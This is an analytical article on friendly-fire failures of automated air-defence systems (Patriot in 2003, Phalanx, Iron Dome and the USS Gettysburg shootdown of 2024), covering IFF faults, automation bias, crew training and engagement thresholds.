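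It is uncertain what the battery's crew were doing. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claimed, without naming a source, that they had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If the claim is true, nobody was at the console to supervise the system or override a launch.

Patriot batteries locked on to friendly aircraft often enough to change how pilots flew. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the air-power analyst Benjamin Lambeth as reporting that several aircrews had dropped chaff, manoeuvred hard and called airborne controllers to make a Patriot battery break its lock. Each lock-on also raised the chance that a pilot would fire on the battery.

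### The Hornet

The US Navy Hornet was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk when it came within range of Patriot batteries near Karbala. According to Central Command's account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which designated the flight path as a missile track. Seconds later another battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake and concluded that it and the unit it was defending were the target. The operators became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile", and the command centre ordered two launches.

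Three reports that agree are strong evidence only if their errors are independent. If a report from one battery multiplies the odds of a real missile by 20, two independent reports multiply them by 400. But if whatever causes a false report from the first battery nearly always causes one from the second, the combined figure stays close to 20. Both batteries were the same type of system, and the command centre was working from what they sent it.

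Hawley gives a different account of how the incident ended. He writes that the launchers were on standby and the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles when the tactical director at battalion level gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted only to prepare, but he either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot, and the first launcher to become ready fired automatically. According to Central Command's summary, people ordered the launch. The two accounts can be reconciled if investigators treated the order to make the launchers ready as an order to fire, since it had that effect.

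The accounts also disagree about the track. Central Command said that operators mistook the jet for a missile but did not explain how. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference between radars, so it was neither a missile nor the Hornet. In this account, the interceptor flew to the false track, switched on its own seeker and found the aircraft nearby. If that is right, a perfect IFF set on the Hornet might not have helped, because the Patriot crew didn't know they were shooting at an aircraft and had no reason to challenge it.

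NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that investigators also found that soldiers had broken standard launch procedures, but the public summary gave no details. A Central Command spokeswoman said that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley reports that an Army board had recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

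### Two wrong shots in eleven

US Patriot units made eleven engagements in the campaign, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Hawley and others cite the latter as 18% of the total. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, thought the rate unacceptable and asked the Army Research Laboratory to investigate.

The figure is arithmetically correct but too uncertain to rely on heavily. With one fewer mistaken engagement it would have been 10%, and with one more, 25%. If the eleven engagements were independent draws from a fixed error rate, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 52%. But they weren't really independent, because commanders changed their procedures after the first shootdown.

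The share of Patriot shots that hit the wrong target is very different from the risk to a friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board estimated that with some 60 Patriot units deployed, the radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. At a million observations, an error rate of two in a million is enough to produce two shootdowns. Because Patriot engaged only nine real targets, those two mistakes made up nearly a fifth of all shots.

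### What the inquiries blamed

| Inquiry | Main causes | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| UK Board of Inquiry and the commander who reviewed it (Tornado only) | Broad missile criteria; weak rules of engagement; training to fire early; missing communications and Mode 1 codes; the Tornado's IFF fault; flight routes that ignored the batteries | Check IFF by radio after take-off; warn aircrew of every kind of IFF failure; plan airspace more closely |
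| Defense Science Board | Poor Mode 4 IFF; air defence systems that did not share data; a largely automatic protocol in skies full of friendly aircraft | Repair Mode 4; create safe return corridors; give operators more control through new software, displays and training |
| Army Research Laboratory | Automation that left crews an ill-defined role; known classification errors that nobody fixed; rote drills and unquestioning trust | Make soldiers the real decision makers; raise the expertise of crews |
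| McCarthy (Tornado only) | Weak controls at every level from the battery to the combined headquarters | Fit the missile criteria to the theatre; check IFF codes independently; limit the use of cut-off batteries; train crews to classify tracks themselves |

Of these, the UK Board came closest to blaming the threshold. It said the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq, but its published recommendations do not include that change. Patriot was an American system, so the Board could do little more than send its report to the US inquiries and ask British liaison officers to follow up. Central Command put more weight on the failed transponder. Ivor Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said no single cause was to blame.

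The Defense Science Board thought the automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks, but Iraq had fired only nine missiles in thirty days. The Board was also puzzled that no one had properly fixed Mode 4, which had performed poorly in many exercises. A spokesman for Raytheon, the manufacturer, told SpaceNews that the Board's findings confirmed that Patriot had performed as designed. That may well be true, but some of the Board's criticism was of the design itself.

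McCarthy worked from the two public reports and had no new evidence about the night. His method, developed by the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, treats an accident as a failure of control. At each level of an organisation, the analyst asks what limits that level should have imposed on the one below, and why it did not. Applied to the Tornado shootdown, this moves attention away from the Patriot crew. McCarthy argues that battalion headquarters could have sent narrower missile criteria by voice and that the crew could have typed them in. Someone also chose to let the battery operate without its data link, because troops at Camp Doha needed protection. He also found a gap in the British checks. Ground crew would presumably test an aircraft's IFF against the codes they had just loaded, which shows that the set works but not that the codes are right.

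If McCarthy is correct about the typed criteria, part of Patriot's threshold was a setting that units could have changed in the field, but none did. He admits that the right setting is hard to find, since criteria that are too narrow would miss real missiles. The Board of Inquiry had an easier problem because it already knew which missiles Iraq possessed.

### Supervising a machine that is usually right

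Hawley traces the shootdowns to the choice to use Patriot's automatic mode. That mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were few friendly objects to hit. When the Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, its guidance was not to use the automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles because the steps were too complex and too fast for people to carry out. Hawley reports several near misses with friendly aircraft in that war, but the Army still drew confidence from it and came to teach crews to trust the system without question.

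He argues that supervising an automatic system erodes the skill needed to overrule it. A person who controls a system by hand practises judgement all day, while a supervisor mostly watches the system make correct decisions. Attention fades during the long uneventful periods, which Vane summed up as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Without practice, the supervisor's skill declines, and so does their sense of what is happening in the sky. When an unusual track appears that the software was not built to handle, the supervisor needs a deeper understanding of the system to overrule it than a manual operator ever did.

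*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) describes a Catch-22 in which designers automate a task because they think the machine does it better than people, and then leave a person to catch the machine's mistakes. The report counts a decision to fire or not to fire as "positive human control" only if it comes from conscious thought rather than uncritical acceptance of the system's recommendation. By that standard, a crew member who presses the button on every prompt does not have positive control of the weapon.

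Experiments support the part of this argument about checking. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave 80 students a simulated flying task, some with a computer that flagged events and recommended actions and some with only the instruments. Students with the computer noticed 59% of the events it failed to flag, while students without it noticed 97% of those events. When the computer gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the other instruments were accurate and contradicted it. The students had little at stake, so the percentages don't carry over to a missile crew.

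*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports a later experiment that was closer to the air defender's task, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. Over-reliance was most common among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew most. This fits Hawley's emphasis on expertise, but the participants were members of the public, not air defenders.

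Neither experiment tests whether skill erodes over years of supervision. Hawley bases that claim mainly on experience with airline pilots who depend heavily on automated flight controls. A simpler possible explanation for the Patriot evidence is that many operators in 2003 never had the skill in the first place, because after 1991 the Army put less experienced people in its crews and cut their training. Hawley concludes that, in either case, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

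Classification errors had also appeared in operational tests before the war. The Army assumed operators would compensate for them, but according to Hawley, nobody verified this in testing.

### What changed in training

The Army Research Laboratory spent five years after its first report trying to get its recommendations adopted. The earliest evidence, from a 2006 test of new Patriot software, was discouraging. The unit preparing for the test completed its training events, but individuals and crews did not meet their performance targets. During the test, simulated fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still far too common. The Army mostly ignored these problems in its request to release the software.

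The laboratory then built a demonstration course with the Army's air defence school. It combined stand-alone trainers, prototype lessons and expert soldiers as instructors with deliberate practice, which is repeated work on hard cases with feedback. Soldiers from an operational Patriot unit took part. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley reported positive results for both performance and reception, though he gave no scores and was judging his own team's project. Units could afterwards acquire the extra trainers, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which he considered more important.

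The Army also changed the equipment. Putting launchers on standby had proved a poor safeguard, so it added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. Making a launcher ready would no longer be enough to fire it, as it had been in the Hornet case. The control can't ensure that the operator's consent is well informed.

By 2017 Patriot courses included incidents like those of 2003, and instructors taught trainees how to question the computer's classification. Hawley still thought training was too short and that operators changed jobs too soon to become proficient. Similar errors kept occurring in software tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

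### The comparison with Aegis

The Navy's Aegis ships face a similar problem but are organised differently. In 2003 two people in a van ran a Patriot engagement, whereas an Aegis ship has a combat centre with a larger team and a captain at hand. After the shootdowns the Army moved towards the naval arrangement by testing a fire coordination centre at battalion level, which Hawley likens to the combat centre on an Aegis cruiser. The firing decision would be made there instead of in the van.

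A second difference is how finely a crew can adjust the automation. Hawley complains that Patriot's automatic mode is nearly all or nothing, with few points where an operator can influence the logic. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) contrasts this with Aegis, whose crews use doctrine statements to set the degree of automation separately for each kind of threat, and stresses how much time they spend planning and rehearsing those choices. A captain who has written the rule for one kind of missile is more likely to know when the system will fire than a tactical director who has forgotten which mode his batteries are in.

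The Navy's record is somewhat worse than this contrast suggests. Vincennes was an Aegis ship with a full combat centre, and its crew convinced one another that they were seeing a descending fighter, much as the two batteries and their command centre reinforced one another's mistake over Karbala. The Army could have learned from the Vincennes shootdown, but Hawley found that twenty years of Patriot assessments never mentioned it, although human-factors specialists had discussed it widely.

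### Would slower fire have cost lives?

Patriot's defenders point to the automation's record against ballistic missiles. Crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened defended areas, and none caused damage or deaths. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation, a Washington think tank, told SpaceNews that Patriot had probably saved hundreds of lives, and hoped that the friendly-fire shootdowns would not lead to changes that slowed future operations. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, replied in effect that operators could have more say without adding much time.

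Spring gave no calculation for his estimate, but the argument is sound for ballistic missiles. They leave little time to react, and nine of the ten tracks Patriot engaged as ballistic missiles were real. Hawley agrees that ballistic missiles need more automation than the semi-automatic mode provides, and that a crew that interferes too much could be overwhelmed in a mass attack.

The case for speed is much weaker against anti-radiation missiles. During the campaign, Patriot engaged only one track that it had classified as an anti-radiation missile, and that track was the Tornado. Tighter criteria or a short wait would therefore not have weakened the defense against the attacks that Iraq actually made. An anti-radiation missile could have killed a crew, but the one that hit a Patriot radar came from the American F-16 and injured nobody.

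After the Hornet was lost, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own approval for each engagement, which slowed the response to every class of target. Hawley thought this effectively took Patriot out of the war, since a ballistic missile often arrives before such approval can. No more Iraqi ballistic missiles came in that campaign, so the restriction was never tested. By Hawley's account, similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

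## Phalanx and Iron Dome, which fire on trajectory

In 2003, Patriot had difficulty telling a jet coming in to land from a missile. Phalanx, the gun that serves as a US Navy ship's last defence, and Iron Dome, an Israeli missile system, largely avoid this problem because their usual targets move in ways that aircraft seldom do. Phalanx was built to stop anti-ship missiles, and Iron Dome to stop short-range rockets. Airliners don't fly just above the sea towards a warship at 300 metres a second, and no aircraft follows the arc of a mortar bomb.

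A system that fires only at such objects can use narrower criteria and doesn't need to identify their owners. Few things in the sky meet its criteria and most of those are hostile, so the probability *p* in the cost rule is high before anyone looks for more evidence. Phalanx doesn't use IFF. The US Army's Avenger, which shoots at aircraft, carries an IFF set that sorts them into positive friend, possible friend and unknown, according to the Department of the Army's *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022).

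### Phalanx from search to ceasing fire

Watts and Bode give the distances at which Phalanx takes each step in automatic mode. The times below are calculated from those distances for a missile that flies straight at the ship.

| Distance | What Phalanx does | Time to impact at 300 m/s | Time to impact at 700 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 miles | The search radar picks up the object; the software starts a track and gives it a priority | 54 seconds | 23 seconds |
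| 5 miles | The software has confirmed a threat; a second radar locks on | 27 seconds | 11 seconds |
| About 2 miles | The gun opens fire | 11 seconds | 5 seconds |

According to published descriptions, the software applies three kinematic tests to confirm a threat. The object must be getting closer. Its speed must be between a minimum and a maximum, which the operator can adjust within limits. And it must be able to hit the ship, either on its current course or after a turn.

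The last test can include objects that aren't heading for the ship. Suppose an object is 8 kilometres away and would pass 1 kilometre to one side of the ship. It needs to turn only about 7 degrees to hit, so ignoring it would be unsafe. But a friendly aircraft on the same course could also make that turn.

Once the gun fires, its radar follows both the target and the outgoing rounds and corrects the aim. The gun keeps firing until the target is destroyed or no longer a threat, then moves to the next target or ceases fire and resumes searching. At 75 rounds a second, a full magazine of 1,550 lasts about 20 seconds.

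Phalanx can run in semi-automatic or automatic mode. Crews use automatic mode when they expect attacks that leave too little time to deliberate. US policy exempts supervised defences against such attacks from the senior review it requires for many other autonomous weapons. As with other close-in weapons, the operator's most useful power is probably to hold fire before an engagement starts.

### The land version

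The US Army mounts Phalanx on a trailer to protect bases from rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs. This version adds a test of where the round will land. Its search radar passes an object to the tracking radar only if the object threatens the protected area, and the gun engages only rounds predicted to land inside that area. Other radars feed the same command system, which can use their data to confirm a track.

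A base's own helicopters, drones and artillery shells also fly overhead. The Department of the Army therefore expects units to positively identify targets and clear fires, which means checking that friendly forces are not in the way. It allows the platoon leader to go directly to the base commander for authority to engage. It also recommends putting one of the unit's leaders in the part of the operations centre that handles surveillance and fires, where that person can identify drones and clear fires more quickly.

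Much of this has to happen before the attack, since a mortar bomb may be in the air for well under a minute. The crew can tell from the trajectory that the bomb is a threat, but they need separate information about what else is in that part of the sky. The land gun's ammunition gives some further protection because its shells destroy themselves if they miss, while the naval gun fires solid tungsten rounds that carry on until they hit something.

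### Two Phalanx errors

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired two anti-ship missiles toward the American battleship Missouri. Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of material that produces false radar echoes. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff. Four rounds hit Missouri, two to three miles away, but injured nobody.

In this case the system apparently fired automatically. Watts and Bode describe the event as a malfunction, which fits the published tests, because a drifting cloud shouldn't look like a fast missile closing on the ship. The fault was therefore probably in the criteria or in the radar data used to apply them. Crew procedure also mattered. A hold-fire order would have protected Missouri, but it would have left Jarrett without its last defence while two missiles were in the air.

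In 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft, mainly because of an error of procedure. The A-6 was towing a practice target, and the Phalanx locked on to the aircraft instead. A review board found that the gun was in manual control and that the gunnery officer gave the order to fire while the aircraft was still within range. The crew ejected safely. Tighter kinematic criteria would have helped little, because an aircraft and the target it tows fly at the same speed along nearly the same path, so safety depended on the officer waiting until the aircraft had left the area.

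### Iron Dome's predicted impact point

Iron Dome estimates where a rocket will land and checks whether anything there is worth defending. Once a simple rocket's motor has burnt out, gravity and air resistance determine most of its remaining path, so the system can predict the landing point from radar measurements of the rocket's position and speed.

Ignoring air resistance, a rocket at height *h* with upward speed *w* will hit level ground after

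*t* = (*w* + √(*w*² + 2*gh*)) / *g* seconds,

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Multiplying *t* by the horizontal speed gives the distance it will still travel. As an invented example, a rocket at 2,000 metres, climbing at 150 metres a second and moving forward at 200, will land about 41 seconds later and 8.1 kilometres further on. A 2% error in its forward speed moves the predicted impact point by about 160 metres. Longer tracking reduces the error but uses up the decision window.

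The system compares this point with a map of defended areas and doesn't intercept a rocket that will fall on open ground. Under the cost rule, even a track that is certainly a rocket isn't worth an interceptor if it will land in an empty field, because the cost *M* of letting it through is close to zero. The quality of the decision then depends largely on the map, including how wide a margin it leaves for prediction errors and for people outside the towns.

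In an invented example, 100 rockets have predicted impact points spread evenly over a square 10 kilometres on each side. A round town with a radius of 2 kilometres is in the middle of the square. The battery has 60 interceptors and fires two at each rocket it engages.

| Defended area | Rockets engaged | Interceptors needed | Left from 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town only | 13 | 26 | 34 |
| Town and a margin of 1 km | 28 | 56 | 4 |
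| Town and a margin of 2 km | 50 | 100 | None, and 40 short |

A margin of 1 kilometre more than doubles the number of engagements, because area grows with the square of the radius. Suppose that one rocket predicted to land in the margin will actually hit the town, and that two interceptors always stop a rocket. Defending the wider area then takes 30 extra interceptors and prevents one hit on the town.

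Defending the wider area is safer against a single raid and may be worthwhile if the battery can reload. If an identical raid comes before it reloads, the battery can engage only two more rockets, and twelve hit the town. A battery that defended only the town has enough interceptors for both raids, and one rocket hits the town in each.

The open-ground rule seems to save a lot of interceptors. Binnie (2019) reported Israeli army figures for two days of fighting in May 2019, when militants in Gaza launched 690 rockets and Iron Dome intercepted 240. The army put Iron Dome's success rate against rockets fired at urban areas at 86%. If that rate covers every rocket the batteries engaged, they engaged about 280 and did not engage the other 410 or so, including any that fell short inside Gaza.

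The success rate is little help in judging whether the defended areas were well chosen, because a rocket that kills someone outside them would presumably not count as a failed interception. The published counts are also sometimes incomplete. CSIS's *IDF Deploys Additional Iron Dome Defenses* (2018) lists about 200 rockets and mortar shells for a weekend in July 2018. Of these, 73 struck open areas and 37 were intercepted, which leaves around 90 with no stated outcome.

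### Interceptors fired at gunfire

Late on 25 March 2018, Iron Dome batteries in southern Israel launched interceptors at what turned out to be machine-gun fire from a Hamas exercise in Gaza. Ahronheim (2018), in *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction*, counted 10 interceptors. TWZ's *Watch Iron Dome Accidentally Launch 11 Interceptors At Machine Gun Fire* reported 11, in at least three salvos, and Gross, in *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing*, reported about 20. Ahronheim and Gross both put the price of an interceptor at $50,000, while Guttman (2018), in *IDF official*, put it at $100,000. These figures imply a total cost of between $500,000 and $2 million.

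Analysts noticed that every explosion in the sky was an interceptor destroying itself after finding no target, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Iron Dome detected machine gun fire across the border, officials say*. The army admitted forty minutes after the sirens there had been no rockets.

Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, who commanded Israel's air defences, said there had been no human or technical error. The army had made the system more sensitive because of demonstrations planned along the Gaza border. The gunfire seemed to be heading for the community of Zikim and, Haimovich said, "acted ballistically for all intents and purposes". Any bullet does, because it has no engine and falls in an arc. The system could not distinguish gunfire from a rocket by the shape of its path, so it needed other evidence, such as size or speed. Haimovich did not say which criteria the army had loosened.

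The press accounts don't name the operating mode. Haimovich said that "we had five seconds to decide" and that the battery commander was right to intercept, which suggests that a person ordered or at least approved the launches. That person had little basis for refusing, with only five seconds to decide and a track that the system had already classified as a rocket.

Haimovich's claim that nobody made an error is defensible if an error means departing from the setting. By his account, the army had deliberately lowered the threshold, and both the system and the crew kept to it. The result was still a false engagement, and an inquiry that checked only compliance would have missed the cause.

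The army also had reason to expect the 2018 incident. In November 2015, a battery at Ashkelon fired an interceptor at gunfire after upgrades had made the system highly sensitive (Ynetnews, *False alarm causes Iron Dome to fire interceptor missile*, 2015). In 2018, Haimovich promised that his forces would learn from the event (Ynetnews, *Iron Dome system triggered due to 'system oversensitivity'*). He announced no specific change and said he would continue to minimise risk, even at a high price.

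False identifications continued. The Jerusalem Post's *Rocket alert sirens sound near Gaza border* describes another launch, which the army attributed to "incorrect identification". The Times of Israel's *IDF opens probe after rocket alarms ‘unnecessarily’ sound in Sderot, border towns* describes a later case in which Iron Dome launched interceptors after apparently misidentifying a drone. Gunfire set off the sirens again the next day. None of these reports gives the system's mode or identifies who decided to launch, so they can't show whether crews had become more careful.

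The army reacted differently when rockets got through. After one barrage injured Chinese workers in southern Israel, the air force found and fixed a technical problem and published its first findings within two days. Ynetnews' *IDF probe finds, fixes Iron Dome glitch during Gaza barrage* gives a success rate of 90.5% after the repair. The comparison is a little unfair because a fault is easier to fix than a policy, but the difference fits Haimovich's stated preference for wasting interceptors over missing a rocket.

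That preference is reasonable if a false launch costs only money. The false launch in 2018 also sent thousands of people to shelters, and Gross pointed out that repeated false alarms may make residents take sirens less seriously. Israeli tanks later fired on two Hamas positions. Gross thought the army might have believed the exercise was aimed at Israel, although the tank fire was reported about two hours after the launches, well after the army had admitted there were no rockets. The army said it took all fire towards Israeli territory seriously. The false launch may therefore not have caused the retaliation, but it shows how little time there might be to correct a mistake before it leads to more shooting.

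### Scarcity as a reason to hold fire

Haimovich said he would intercept things in quiet times that he would leave alone in an emergency, and would fire two interceptors at a threat if necessary. This reverses the usual pattern, in which a raid lowers the engagement threshold.

The version of the cost rule that includes the value of interceptors explains the difference. If a false engagement harms nobody, the rule is to fire when *p* > *c*/(*kM*), where *c* is the value of the interceptor, *k* is its chance of hitting, and *M* is the damage a rocket would do. Suppose *k* is 0.9. If an interceptor is worth a hundredth of *M* in quiet times, the threshold is about 0.01, so the battery should fire at almost anything. If it is worth half of *M* in wartime, because it may soon be the only one left to stop another rocket, the threshold rises to about 0.56.

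Haimovich said in 2018 that he did not fear running out of interceptors. By Ahronheim's figures, Iron Dome had ten batteries that year, each with three or four launchers holding 20 interceptors, which makes 600 to 800 ready to fire. In May 2021 militants launched 4,070 rockets in ten days, 610 of which failed and fell inside Gaza, according to Janes. Firing one interceptor at each of the other 3,460 would have emptied the 2018 launchers at least four times. Crews can reload, but only from a finite stock, so the open-ground rule would be hard to abandon at that rate of fire even if cost didn't matter.

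It is harder to show that shortages changed which threats Israel engaged in the wars of 2023 to 2026. Airwars, a group that documents civilian harm, reproduces an Israeli news report from 1 March 2026 about an Iranian missile that killed nine people in Beit Shemesh. According to the report, crews had not fired Arrow, an interceptor for longer-range ballistic missiles, and the other interceptors failed. Rationing could explain this, but so could late tracking or a decision that another system was better placed. One engagement can't settle the question without information about the orders in force and the stocks available that day.

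Officials quoted in the same coverage said Iran had switched from massive barrages to smaller, dispersed launches, which they found more manageable. Smaller launches reduce saturation because fewer missiles arrive at once, but they don't reduce the total number of interceptors needed if Iran fires as many missiles over a longer period. A defence can therefore cope well with each attack and still have to become more selective later in the war.

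### Where trajectory is poor evidence

Slow drones are difficult for both kinds of test. A drone under power has no fixed arc, so its present course only weakly predicts where it will come down. It may also fly below the minimum speed for Phalanx to engage. Suppose that limit is 100 metres a second and the drone flies at 50. Lowering the limit to 40 would let the gun engage the drone, but also a helicopter flying at 70. The test would no longer select only fast, inbound objects, so someone would again have to identify each track.

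Changes to the equipment support this. Later versions of Phalanx added control stations so that operators could see and identify targets before firing. Raytheon, the manufacturer, describes this as a feature for use against helicopters and fast boats at sea and for confirming threats on land. According to Watts and Bode, early models with these stations needed a person to aim the gun at small boats. They also quote a sales manager at Thales, which makes Crotale, on why the company added a thermal camera to that system. He said radar can show that something is flying, but the camera can show whether it is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone. He had a commercial interest in promoting the camera, but radar does have this limitation.

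Friendly aircraft cause a different problem because some need to fly towards the defender. A jet returning to its ship is getting closer and could turn to hit it, so it meets two of Phalanx's three criteria for firing. Only the third, the speed limits, might exclude it, and a minimum speed high enough to exclude every jet would also exclude subsonic missiles. IFF or a reserved flight path could help identify the jet as friendly, but the gun doesn't use IFF, and its crew has to hold fire for aircraft on the reserved path.

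An aircraft can also be in danger without being the target. A crew may correctly identify an incoming missile and still hit a helicopter behind it, because the missile's path doesn't show what is beyond it. On land, clearance of fires is meant to prevent this. A ship's crew has to keep friendly aircraft and ships out of the gun's arc or stop the gun from firing in their direction, and either measure can leave a gap that a missile might come through.

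## The mistaken engagement by USS Gettysburg in 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets in the Red Sea as they flew towards the carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts to land. One missile destroyed one jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived, and the other missile narrowly missed the second jet. Gettysburg's crew believed both jets were cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement in Yemen that had been attacking shipping in the Red Sea for about a year.

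The Navy released a redacted version of its investigation on 4 December 2025. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the engagement to a lack of joint training, a lack of cohesion in the group, and a crew that did not speak up. Reporters who read the 152-page report found much more in it, including a fault in the ship's identification equipment.

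### From the air strike to the second missile

The strike group had been in the Red Sea for about a week when it launched its first attack on the Houthis. Marine Corps Times uses the investigation to reconstruct much of what happened next.

| Time on 21 December (GMT, three hours behind Yemen) | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 17:00 | Truman launches its planned strikes on Yemen |
| About 18:00 to just after 21:00 | Link 16, the data network that joins the ships and aircraft, is down |
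| During the night | The Houthis respond with missiles and drones, and commanders reassign some strike jets to air defence |
| Shortly before 23:25 | The jets return, and a new watch takes over in Gettysburg's combat centre |
| 23:25 | Gettysburg fires at the first jet; a lawyer on the strike group's staff sees friendly symbols on a supposed missile; someone calls "Stop shooting at us" over the radio |
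| 23:26 | Gettysburg fires at the second jet |
| Until almost 23:30 | The strike group's battle watch captain gives no order to stop |

The group was under attack that night. It shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, and crews reported more drones in the air, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. The attack came sooner than Gettysburg's crew had expected. The ship's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that the reassignment of the strike jets surprised him, and he called his superiors to voice concern.

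The first jet was a tanker that had been refuelling other aircraft. Its crew saw the missile leave the cruiser and assumed it was chasing a drone, until it turned towards them. The second jet had recently taken fuel from the first. Its crew saw the explosion, then a second missile climbing towards them, and the pilot used his afterburners to get away. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes him as saying the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind his jet. He had seen its motor burn out before it reached him. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the missile deactivated before impact, but does not say whether anyone on the ship deactivated it.

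Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it. The press accounts do not explain what stopped this engagement. An explanation would be useful because whatever stopped it had not prevented the first two.

### What Aegis did and what the captain decided

The Navy says the captain decided to fire. The press accounts do not give the operating mode of the ship's Aegis system, but they describe a person deciding to fire based on a wrong identification, as happened on Vincennes.

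Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, described the automated check in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, which appeared about nine months before the Navy released its findings. He said that Aegis automatically sends an encrypted IFF challenge, Mode 5, before any missile shot and will not fire at a target that replies correctly. He added that, with the group under attack, the escorts had to destroy anything they could not positively identify as friendly, which is close to the definition of *weapons free*.

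The automatic IFF check blocks a shot only when a friendly reply gets through. If the jet's transponder fails, the ship's receiver fails, or the reply gets stuck in the software, Aegis allows the engagement to continue. Blocking fire whenever the IFF equipment is known to be faulty would have protected the jets, but it would have left the carrier exposed to any cruise missile that arrived before a repair. Few captains would accept that during an attack. Warning the captain that a missing reply currently means little would leave the ship able to defend itself, provided that the system can detect its own fault.

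### Faulty identification and data links

On the day of the engagement, Fortune (2024) noted that ships in a battle group share radar and radio links, which made the mistake hard to understand. According to the investigators, most of the links that should have corrected the mistake were working badly.

Gettysburg's IFF had failed intermittently throughout the deployment. Sailors on duty at the consoles described old replies that stayed on the display, Mode 5 replies that did not appear, and replies that the system did not match with tracks from other ships. Link 16, a network on which each aircraft automatically reports its own position and identity, had also deteriorated over the preceding weeks. A working link would have identified the jets without IFF.

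The radar picture was also poor. Because a helicopter was landing on Gettysburg, the ship had to reduce its radar coverage until shortly before it fired. The radar on the E-2D, the carrier's airborne warning aircraft, also had problems. Gaps in coverage matter because a track's history helps identify it. A jet that the ship has followed all evening is easy to recognise, but if it reappears nearby after a gap, it looks like a new track, as a low-flying missile does when it comes over the horizon.

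Eyer had reported that this happened. According to his informants, at least one operator received a friendly reply from the jet before the helicopter landed, and after the gap the crew took the same aircraft for an incoming missile. Another operator recognised the jet by its radar emissions and pressed a button to report this, but the message got stuck in the ship's computer. These details are second-hand, and the press accounts of the investigation do not confirm them. His article still deserves some weight because the Navy later confirmed several of its other claims, including faults in the software that handles IFF.

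The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) states that no mechanical failures contributed to the engagement. That is hard to accept because the same article lists the IFF fault among the reasons the jets appeared as unknown.

Such a fault can make silence much weaker evidence that a track is a missile. Suppose that 2 missiles and 10 returning jets approach the carrier, and that missiles never answer IFF. If only 1 jet in 50 fails to answer, silence multiplies the odds of a missile by 50, from 0.2 to 10, so a silent track is a missile with probability 0.91. If a fault hides the replies of half the jets, silence only doubles the odds, to 0.4, and the probability is 0.29, but a crew unaware of the fault will still act on 0.91.

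The Washington Times reports that the watch team that had just taken over on Gettysburg did not know about the IFF malfunction. Other crew members did know about the ship's IFF trouble, so the failure was partly in the handover.

### Three days back with the group

Gettysburg was the strike group's air defence command ship, but it had operated with the other ships for only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. It had rejoined them only three days earlier.

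Training before the deployment had also been short. The Navy had planned ten days of exercises at sea for the whole group but cut them to two because it lacked a tanker to refuel the ships. One strike group official told investigators that the staff never had the chance to find out that something did not work and try another way.

The clearest consequence was that Gettysburg took no part in planning the strike of 21 December. Members of the watch team did not know when the jets would leave, how they would return, or how the Houthis might respond. The air wing had prepared an air defence briefing, but the group's air and missile defence commander had not fully approved it, and it did not reach every unit.

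A return plan helps a crew identify friendly aircraft without relying on transponders. If the crew knows that six jets will come back along a given path between 23:00 and 23:30, a track on that path at 23:25 is probably one of them. But observers on Gettysburg believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed. Anyone who believed this would leave the 10 jets in the example above out of the calculation and conclude that almost every inbound track was hostile. The false belief was at least as dangerous as the IFF fault because it would have made even a correct reading of the IFF evidence misleading.

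The belief was easier to accept because the ship had spent the previous hours fighting off missiles and drones. Business Insider reports some confusion over whether the attack had ended, and a crew that expects another missile will probably read an unknown track as one. The investigators also mentioned fatigue, and thought physiological and psychological factors might have weakened the watch team's understanding of events.

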